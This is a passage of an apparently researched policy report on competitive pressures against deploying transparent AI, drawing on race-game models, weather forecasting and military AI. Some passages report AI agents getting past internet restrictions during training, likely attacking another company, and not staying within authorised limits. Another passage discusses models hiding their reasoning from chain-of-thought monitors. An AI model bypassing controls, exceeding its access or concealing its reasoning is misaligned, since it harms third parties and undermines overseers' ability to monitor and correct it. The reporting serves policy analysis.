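| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, and two unsafe companies earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, each company does best by matching its rival, so two safe companies have no reason to switch to being unsafe throughout. But two unsafe companies have no reason to become safe either. Even at 90%, a company that expects its rival to be unsafe earns slightly more by being unsafe too (6.8) than by being safe (5.4).

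Restraint is more fragile than the table suggests, because a company can gain by cheating only once. Playing one unsafe round in nine is enough to win the whole prize if the rival never responds. Even if the maximum risk of a setback were 90%, the company's risk would be only 10%, and its expected payoff would be about 99 instead of 59. The rival can remove the lead by playing one unsafe round itself, if the race has not already ended. Restraint therefore depends on companies noticing when a rival cheats and responding in time.

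Safe development also becomes less profitable as more companies join the race. Pham and colleagues extended the game to as many as five companies. If all N companies develop safely, each earns 4/N − 1 per round, which is 1.0 with two companies, zero with four and −0.2 with five. If all develop unsafely, each earns 4/N, which is still 0.8 with five companies.

None of these researchers wrote about transparent artifacts. Reading "safe" as "deploy only transparent artifacts" is this report's interpretation, and the fit is loose. Like the safe company that falls behind in the game, a laboratory that sold only programs would earn less in each round and could buy less computing for its next model. But the game probably understates the loss of income. In the game, an unsafe company earns 2.4 times as much as it would by staying safe alongside a safe rival, whereas the rough estimate for business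 tasks was that fixed programs could take over only 2% to 13% of spending on language models. The game may overstate the loss of speed, because the laboratory could keep training models for its own use.

The risks differ too, because a setback in the game hurts only the company that took the risk, whereas outsiders would bear much of the damage from a real disaster.

### What people did in the race

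Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 of these people made from the second round onward. The stakes were small, with the 100-unit prize worth £2. Participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time overall. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%.

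Theory predicted a much stronger response to risk than the real participants showed. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Players could always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with a safe or unsafe move and then copy the rival's last move. With one standard setting, the model predicted unsafe play 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at the three levels of risk. At 60% risk, the most successful strategy starts unsafe and then copies, so two players who use it stay unsafe for the whole race. The model's predictions were closer to the participants' behaviour when the researchers assumed that people often pick strategies that earn less.

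The researchers' main predictions, registered in advance, failed. Participants acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, came from later exploratory analysis.

That finding is fragile. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move a player from a 50% chance to 57%. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first move. After rounds in which the player had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed. A simpler analysis that combined all these situations found, if anything, slightly more unsafe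 play by players who were ahead.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the simpler analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had made one. Some pairs may have been more aggressive than others from the start, which would produce a similar pattern. When the researchers allowed for these differences, using the kind of analysis they had registered, the effect shrank and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

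If laboratories behave like these participants, one laboratory visibly breaking an agreement to deploy only readable systems could lead others to break it too, regardless of who was ahead. But members of the public playing for a few pounds are a poor stand-in for a company's board. Laboratories also have lawyers, regulators and long-term customers to consider, and their decisions take months.

Language models are an even less reliable guide. Pham and colleagues had seven of them play the game, and their rate of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Such figures are hard to interpret, perhaps because a model can recall the rules without working out the payoffs correctly. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got only 17% of the expected payoffs right.

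### When selfish companies would slow down

In the two-company race, each company faces its own separate danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that share the same danger and ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety, which includes both safety research and society's preparations, improves at a fixed speed g < 1. While the more advanced company is ahead of safety, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

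A company's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Racing adds 1 − g more capability than pacing in each unit of time. If both companies race, the profits of each therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). What happens depends on how this growth compares with λ, a summary of the disaster rate that racing would create:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing.
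- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

The higher limit leaves out β because it describes a company whose rival will race regardless. The rival's progress harms that company whether or not the company slows down, so the only question is how much of its own growth it would give up by slowing down.

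In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate is 0.9, so the companies could end up either pacing or racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. If they start level and safety keeps up, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each company per unit of its initial profit, while permanent racing is worth about 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets only 0.340, so it races too.

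If executives underestimate the chance of disaster, they may race even though pacing would have earned their company more. Evidence of danger could therefore change a company's behaviour without any appeal to the public good, but only if the danger is large enough to threaten its own profits.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a company releases each model some time after building it, and its rival can see only what it has released. A company that secretly starts racing can then build up a lead before the rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, the value of cheating is

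0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

where L is the delay before release. With no delay, cheating is worth 0.345, less than the 0.40 from pacing. At a delay of about 0.61 the two are equal, and with longer delays cheating pays. These units do not correspond to months or years, so the example can't tell us how much secrecy a real agreement could survive. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high enough disaster rate sustains pacing at any delay, and that a low one rules it out at every delay.

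Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay in discovering cheating by reporting on models before release. This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information made races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot punish anybody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can start racing when they discover that a rival has cheated, and that threat helps to hold the agreement together.

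If laboratories agreed to sell only transparent artifacts and one began selling access to its frontier model, its competitors would hear about it almost immediately from customers. They could not as easily detect the laboratory using the model internally to run its business or develop a stronger one. The laboratories might therefore be able to enforce the limit on sales while still competing in secret with the models they use internally.

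### When customers pay for accidents

In race models, safety is usually a loss that companies accept or avoid. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which safety earns money. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the model gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay to make the model safer or pay more for one that is already safe.

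In Tsoy's model, a business's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / n^k

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents with only basic safety training, n is the effective amount of safety data, and k measures how quickly more data help. If k is 0.5, four times as much data halves the accident cost. Since lower costs let a business take customers from its competitors, businesses generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. Here competition between customers improves safety, although it can also squeeze their profits so much that they have less to spend on it.

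The provider may still invest too little because it has to share the gains. Suppose a training programme costs $10 million and would save each of 50 customers $400,000, or $20 million in total. If the provider can recover only 40% of that through higher fees, it would receive $8 million, less than the programme costs, and would cancel it. The customers would have paid the missing $2 million, but nobody collects it because each negotiates its own fee.

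These customer losses are like ΔL, the avoided losses in the inequality for a deployer's choice, except that they affect the laboratory only through what customers will pay. They could lead a laboratory to fix a model that gives bad refunds. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that a single provider serves the whole market and that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. A readable program that cannot attempt most of the model's tasks is less useful, so his results support making black-box models more reliable but not replacing them with readable programs.

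Governments could increase these incentives with safety rules, but the rules would have to apply to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The two share revenue, which rises with the safety of the product. In a simple version of the paper's economic model, each company gets half the revenue, revenue is four times the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

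| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The rule in the second row leads the developer to stop spending on safety, even though products were already safer than the rule requires. It guarantees the developer a final safety level of 1.8 even if the developer spends nothing, so the developer leaves all the safety work to the specialist. Both companies are better off with rules for both than with no rules, because neither can leave the cost to the other. Tsoy's model does not show the same backfiring, which he attributes to differences in how it treats costs, competition and bargaining.

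A law that required hospitals to use explainable systems, but put no duty on the laboratory supplying them, could have a similar effect. The laboratory might sell the same black box and leave the hospital to attach explanations, as many lenders already do.

### What one laboratory could achieve alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how far a laboratory's interests differ from those of its industry. The paper considers several laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a disaster at any one laboratory destroys the future profits of all of them. But arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

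A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. The first term is then 0.75%, the second is 7.5%, and the total is about 8.3%. If the laboratories decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because the prize would go to one of them in any case and they would count all of the hazard instead of a third each.

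In this example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of disaster. A rule shared by all three would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the figures in his example are not forecasts. He set κ so that the laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed, which is part of the reason the prize is important in his results.

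In Gan's model, when one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk across the industry falls much less than if all of them followed the rule. The model leaves out income from customers during the race, so it does not directly cover a laboratory that stops selling its frontier model. Such a laboratory would presumably do even worse, because its rivals could spend the income from its former customers on computing.

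Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common pace if they published all their findings about capabilities immediately, since nobody could get ahead. Easy copying discourages companies from selling readable rule lists, and here it would discourage laboratories from racing. But publishing the programs a frontier model writes would not have the same effect, because competitors could copy them without learning how to build the model.

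### What the laboratories did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race models, in which a company that holds back while its rivals keep racing loses a great deal and achieves little. The condition about a lead resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the company ahead may wait while the follower catches up. The change is a bad sign for an unconditional promise to deploy only transparent artifacts, which would be a greater sacrifice than a temporary pause.

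When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's full hacking and cyber-defence abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The public version refused advanced requests of this kind. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

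OpenAI also interrupted its own development. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) described a two-week pause in August in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Both followed a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had likely carried out. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported a further pause covering the company's most capable models.

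These decisions are evidence against the simplest race models, in which a company always does better by moving faster. OpenAI had strong private reasons to hold back, because an agent that exceeds its authority inside a business's systems could cause serious losses, and OpenAI could lose the customer and face a lawsuit. This is close to Tsoy's mechanism, although the press reports do not show how much weight OpenAI gave to customers, regulators or the wider danger.

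Shelving a new model is also much cheaper than giving up black-box models. Suppose a laboratory's current model earns $100 million a month and its successor would earn $120 million. Shelving the successor for three months costs $60 million in sales. If the laboratory instead withdrew the current model and sold only programs that could do 13% of its work, it would lose $87 million a month, or $261 million over three months. It might recover some of that by writing programs for customers in-house, but customers who want to direct the model themselves would go elsewhere.

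In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for the whole industry to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. They also mention an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing, which had more than 1,300 signatories. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from new competitors.

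Anthropic also committed to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is the recommended measure against hidden development. It helps only if the evaluators can see the most advanced internal models and tell others what they find. Pacing also requires the companies to agree on how fast is safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies can observe the safe level of capability, but in reality the companies may disagree about it.

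On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan explains that it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on the pace of development. He concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster. But if every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the chance of disaster in his example would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the laboratories would respond by putting more of their computing into research.

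All of these were delays to black-box models, limits on them or promises to supervise them, and none committed a company to replacing them with transparent artifacts. Even the strictest measures let laboratories keep selling the black-box models they had already released. Supporters of pacing wanted time to make frontier models safer, whereas Skalse and Tegmark want to avoid having to trust them.

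### Readable reasoning as a smaller test

Many frontier models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. This requires fairly little sacrifice from laboratories, though the model remains a black box and the text may omit or misrepresent what led to the answer. If competition pushed laboratories to give up even this readable reasoning, they would be very unlikely to accept the much larger sacrifice of deploying only transparent artifacts.

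*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. It warns that the opportunity could disappear, for example if developers train models to produce reasoning that looks good, which could result in text that conceals how the models reach their answers. Developers might also build models that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, if these proved more capable or cheaper to run. A developer that keeps the text readable may therefore have to turn down an improvement that a rival accepts.

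In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI described how a developer could use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing to produce each answer. That extra computing is the performance tax that Leike described. There is almost no generality gap, since the smaller model accepts the same requests, and a company could limit the extra computing to risky tasks.

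The same work found that most leading models of late 2025 could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and that reinforcement learning, at the scale then used, had not made them much harder to monitor. The laboratories have since trained much stronger models, and those results can't show whether the newer models' reasoning is as informative.

Customers often see less of a model's reasoning than its developers do. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full reasoning and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. A rival could have used the full text to train its own model. OpenAI could still monitor the full reasoning, so it kept most of the safety benefit.

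## Weather services and armed forces: what states accept

Some states face far more pressure than any company to deploy frontier models, because a state that holds back could lose a war, while a laboratory risks losing customers. National weather services are under much less pressure, since they exchange observations every day and compete mostly for prestige. They also publish detailed comparisons between their readable and learned systems, which armed forces rarely do.

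### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based forecast starts from equations for how air moves, warms and carries water. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, calculates how each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day it wants. Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and the air gets 1°C colder with every 100 km to the west. If nothing else changes, each hour the temperature falls by

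10 m/s × 3,600 s × 1°C / 100,000 m = 0.36°C

Specialists can read the code and check each rule against known physics. But the rules for anything smaller than a grid box, such as a single cloud, are approximations, and nobody could follow a whole global forecast by hand, so these programs are transparent artifacts only in a loose sense.

Readable code doesn't guarantee a quick explanation. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes a French heatwave in April 2025 that the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) underestimated even a day ahead. Months later, the centre was still investigating why.

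A learned forecast comes from a neural network trained on past weather. The network uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later, then uses that prediction as the next starting point. ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, produces a set of slightly different forecasts to show the range of weather that might follow. It has 229 million parameters, and nobody can find a rule relating wind to temperature by reading them.

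### Cheaper and usually more accurate

ECMWF, a forecasting centre supported by 35 countries, put its first learned model into operation on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July. NOAA, the US weather agency, launched three learned or partly learned systems on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The figures below come from the agencies themselves, mainly from ECMWF (2025), Lang and Magnusson, and *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025).

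| System | Reported advantage over the physics-based model | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single (ECMWF) | Up to 20% better on many measures, about 1,000 times less energy per forecast | Coarser grid, 28 km against 9 km |
| AIFS ENS (ECMWF) | Up to 25% better for weather above the surface | Wind near the ground, extreme rain |
| AIGFS (NOAA) | 0.3% of the computing, better tropical cyclone tracks five to six days ahead | Cyclone intensity |
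| AIGEFS (NOAA ensemble) | 9% of the computing | Too little variety among its forecasts |
| HGEFS (NOAA, learned and physics-based ensembles combined) | Better than either ensemble alone | Cyclone intensity |

Some of the reduction in computing comes from the coarser grid. A 28 km grid has about a tenth as many columns of air as a 9 km grid, so a physics-based model would run much faster on it too. When NOAA compared two ensembles at the same resolution, the learned one needed 91% less computing, compared with the 99.7% reduction NOAA reports for the single forecast. The figures also exclude training, as Daryl Kleist of NOAA pointed out in *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*, a CBS News report.

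The accuracy claims vary too. In October 2025 Wang and colleagues described NOAA's learned ensemble as comparable to the physics-based one. Two months later the agency said that, in early results, the learned ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). But the general finding is not in doubt. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, Messori, Lau and colleagues accept that learned models now match or beat physics-based ones on most overall scores. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

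### Record-breaking weather

Forecasts matter most in extreme weather, when a neural network may have few similar days to learn from. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for local temperatures and winds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the records from 1979 to 2017. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records over land, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately.

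Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. The learned models were mostly more accurate when the comparison included all days. HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at nearly all forecast lengths, and the learned models' errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. They concluded that the learned models had a structural problem with conditions outside their training data.

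That would be a strong reason to keep a physics-based model, but other researchers dispute the comparison. The learned models in the study give one number for each place and time, and they are trained to predict the average of what might happen. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38°C or 44°C, and the record is 42°C. The average is 41°C, so a perfect forecast of the average would not show a record, despite the 50% chance of one. An ensemble would show 44°C in about half its forecasts.

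*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, against 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a Google model.

They also used the Brier score, which is the average of

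(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of a record that then occurs scores 0.09, and a 20% forecast scores 0.64, so lower is better. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

A simple statistical correction removed much of that difference. Weather services routinely use such a formula to adjust the centre and spread of their physics-based ensembles. With it, the ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of the heat records entirely, about the same as WeatherNext 2, and its Brier score improved by 14%. A specialist can read both the physics and the correction, so the accuracy gap between readable and learned forecasts of record heat is smaller than it appears in the raw comparison. But the correction also made the ensemble predict too many records, with only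 about 72 occurring for every 100 it forecast.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles and found that their advantage for heat and cold persisted well beyond the old records, but for wind it shrank as the records became more extreme. The paper also re-examined the single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset treated as the truth could reverse the ranking. This matters because one common choice, ERA5, is also the main dataset used to train the learned models.

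The ranking also depends on which mistakes a test penalises. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), HRES predicts records much more often than learned models do. It therefore does well in tests that look only at records that occurred, while learned models do better in tests that penalise false alarms heavily. Once the researchers separated out these tendencies, all the models' forecasts were similarly informative. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), however, the learned models GraphCast and FuXi usually gave the most informative forecasts of extremes after every model received the same kind of statistical adjustment.

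For someone who uses forecasts, the better model depends on the cost of acting. If protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth paying for when

p × L > C

A town that can spend $10,000 on sandbags to prevent $1 million of flood damage should do so whenever the chance of a flood is above 1%, so it can tolerate many false alarms but not a missed flood. If closing an airport costs half as much as the damage it would prevent, the airport should close only when the chance of that damage is above 50%. Messori and colleagues describe a study of temperature and wind forecasts in which the physics-based HRES was worth more than ECMWF's learned model where protection was cheap relative to the damage, and less where it was expensive.

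Learned models still have clearer weaknesses in predicting how strong storms will be. In the studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, they usually predicted a tropical cyclone's path better than physics-based models but underestimated its intensity. An emergency manager might therefore learn earlier which stretch of coast to evacuate but get a worse estimate of the wind there. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain to the southern Alps in a single day. Both of ECMWF's ensembles forecast extreme rain but predicted too little, and the learned one was further off. Lang and Magnusson think its coarser grid was one likely cause, and a finer grid might fix that.

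A network may also predict an event unprecedented in one region if something similar has happened elsewhere. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model predicted the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although the total was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. The models may have learned from similar storms in other regions. In another experiment, a network trained without strong tropical cyclones struggled to predict the most powerful ones. Physics-based models are the safest choice for weather with no close precedent anywhere, though their approximations can fail there too.

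### Why the older models still run

The learned models depend on the physics-based ones. A forecast has to begin with an estimate of the whole atmosphere, including places where nobody has taken a measurement. ECMWF makes this estimate by combining around 60 million observations with an earlier short forecast from its physics-based model. Its learned and physics-based forecasting systems both start from this estimate. ERA5 applies a similar method to past decades, so the data used to train the networks also come partly from a physics-based model.

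Kleist told CBS News that much of the learned models' gain in skill came from training on such analyses. NOAA built its AIGFS by training GraphCast further on NOAA's own analyses and ECMWF's data. The rivalry between the two weather services is also mild. NOAA improved its forecasts with a company's model and a European competitor's data, so neither service could expect to keep a lead for long.

The learned model still depends on the physics-based one after launch. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in 2026, it told users that it had to upgrade the learned model at the same time. It trained the new learned version further on experimental data from the new physics. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some forecasts got worse, particularly temperatures near the ground, though the decline was less visible when the forecasts were compared with observations.

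ECMWF (2026) gave two other reasons for continuing to develop the physics-based system. No other system could provide the full range of forecasts at the resolution users need, and learned systems that work without it were not yet proven in operation. Britain's Met Office takes a similar position in *Exploring future forecasting*, which calls the physics-based approach the foundation of the office's forecasts and severe weather warnings and treats AI as a complement.

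These reasons do not include people's ability to read the equations. The Met Office does value the "physical consistency" of its existing models, meaning that wind, pressure and temperature fit together as they would in real air, but a black-box network could also be consistent in this sense.

The terms in the inequality for a deployer's choice are unusually unfavorable to the readable system, which here is the physics-based model. The black-box model costs less to run, so ΔC is negative, and it is also more accurate on most days. Weather services keep the physics-based model because it supplies something the network needs. A service that already runs it can add a learned forecast with only a small fraction more computing. NOAA's combined ensemble gives services another reason to keep both.

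This protection may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes real-time tests of a network that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. Google's WeatherNext 3, which the Met Office is assessing, also takes in live satellite data. If such models work well enough alone, weather services will have to decide whether a readable physics model is worth paying for in itself. They would probably keep one for a while as a check on the networks, but a government looking for savings could reasonably question its value.

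### What the US military asks of its AI

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under one of them, traceability, relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how developers built it, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable.

That is weaker than requiring the system itself to be transparent. A contractor could document how it trained a neural network, list the data, record the tests and teach operators when the system tends to fail. This would help the department trace a fault, but nobody could read the network's reasons for a decision. The department's rules on autonomous weapons likewise call for realistic testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but don't limit weapons to programs that people can read.

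From 2017 to 2021, the department's research agency, DARPA, also funded a programme on explainable AI, which aimed to make learned systems easier to understand while keeping their performance high. The programme's organisers later reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. That last finding is more encouraging than the result of the apartment-price experiments, in which people who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The two results can both be right, because DARPA's programme covered many tasks and kinds of explanation.

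The department's priorities had shifted by January 2026. On 9 January it issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) opens under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes it as calling AI adoption "a race".

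Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, wrote in the same memorandum that "speed wins", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He told commanders that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for whether a system does what people intend, but the passage is about how quickly the department adopts technology, so Hegseth may have meant agreement among its many offices.

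The sentence is not an instruction to skip testing, and moving fast is compatible with the traceability principle if the documentation is ready in time. But an official who had to choose between an opaque system now and a readable one next year would know that the secretary preferred the one available now. This puts transparent artifacts at a disadvantage, because they tend to arrive later.

### Frontier models and the dispute with Anthropic

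The department has bought access to frontier models directly. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened an internal AI service to its staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to add xAI's Grok to classified and unclassified networks. It also reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, thought the department had used too little AI.

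All of these are black-box models. Much of the work may be ordinary office work, such as summarising documents, where a fixed program can rarely replace a model. A contract ceiling doesn't show how much the department spent, or whether a model had any part in a decision to use force.

The department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about who could limit the use of a model. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In late February Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement to supply classified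 networks.

Neither side proposed replacing Claude with a system people could read, but the dispute is still relevant to any laboratory that wants to supply only such systems. That policy would restrict customers far more than Anthropic's two conditions did. A government that objected to those conditions would probably also object to losing the model altogether, and this one had other suppliers.

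### China's position

Chinese officials have endorsed understandable AI in general terms. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, says that developers should make AI more explainable and predictable and keep it under human control. It also calls for technology that people can review, monitor and trace. In a paper on military AI submitted to a UN weapons conference in December 2021, China said that humans should remain in control of weapons and that states should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage.

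These statements leave states largely free to use neural networks. In 2022 China proposed that states prohibit a category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined by features such as being impossible to stop once started. A weapon that an operator could switch off might fall outside the category no matter how opaque it was.

China's military also plans for wide use of AI. Its 2019 defence white paper said war was moving towards "intelligent" forms, the official term for warfare shaped by AI. In 2024 researchers, some from the military's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on a tool for military questions built from Llama, Meta's openly available language model. The paper shows that Chinese military researchers were interested in black-box models, but it is poor evidence of what units in the field use.

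### Why rivalry favours the stronger system

In war, a small difference in ability can decide who survives. If a readable program stops 90% of incoming missiles and a network stops 95%, twice as many get through with the readable program. A navy may lose a ship for each missile that gets through, whereas a lender can absorb a few more defaults. ΔV could then be larger than any saving or premium that favors the readable program. Even a country that preferred readable systems might feel unable to use them if it thought its enemy had the better interceptor.

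Secrecy makes it harder for two countries to agree not to deploy black-box models. In the race models, restraint depended on rivals discovering cheating quickly, but missiles have no customers who could report that a network is inside. A navy could also run a readable program on a ship during an inspection and load a network that evening. Missile silos are easier to monitor because they take months to build and satellites can photograph them.

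An inspector from a rival state could confirm that a program was readable by reading it, but could also learn how to evade it. If the code told a defence system to ignore anything slower than 50 metres per second, the rival would build slower drones. States could exchange digital fingerprints of their programs, which would reveal later changes without revealing the code. But a fingerprint can't show that the program is readable or that there isn't a second computer on board. Readable code therefore lets a state's own auditors trust a program, but an agreement would need the rival's trust, and showing the rival the code is dangerous.

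### Why commanders may still want readable systems

Commanders also have to plan around their own weapons, and knowing when a system fails can help them more than having the best average accuracy. Suppose a readable program identifies targets correctly 95% of the time and a network does so 98% of the time. The program's rules depend on sharp outlines, so its engineers expect more errors in fog. Fog affects 10% of missions but causes four fifths of the program's errors. If the commander uses the program only in clear weather, its error rate falls to about 1.1%, compared with the network's overall rate of 2%.

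The network's failures might follow a pattern too, and testing could reveal it if someone thought to try the right conditions. This is harder in war because the enemy deliberately creates conditions the tests did not cover. Engineers who can read the rules can at least look for weaknesses before the enemy finds them. They can also repair a rule without wondering what else retraining has changed.

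Failures can do great harm to the side that owns the weapon. A system that shoots down a friendly aircraft kills people on its own side, and one that attacks a neutral ship could bring another country into the war. Investigators would ask the commander why the system failed. An armed force therefore has its own reason to want predictable weapons. In the inequality, this benefit is the avoided losses (ΔL).

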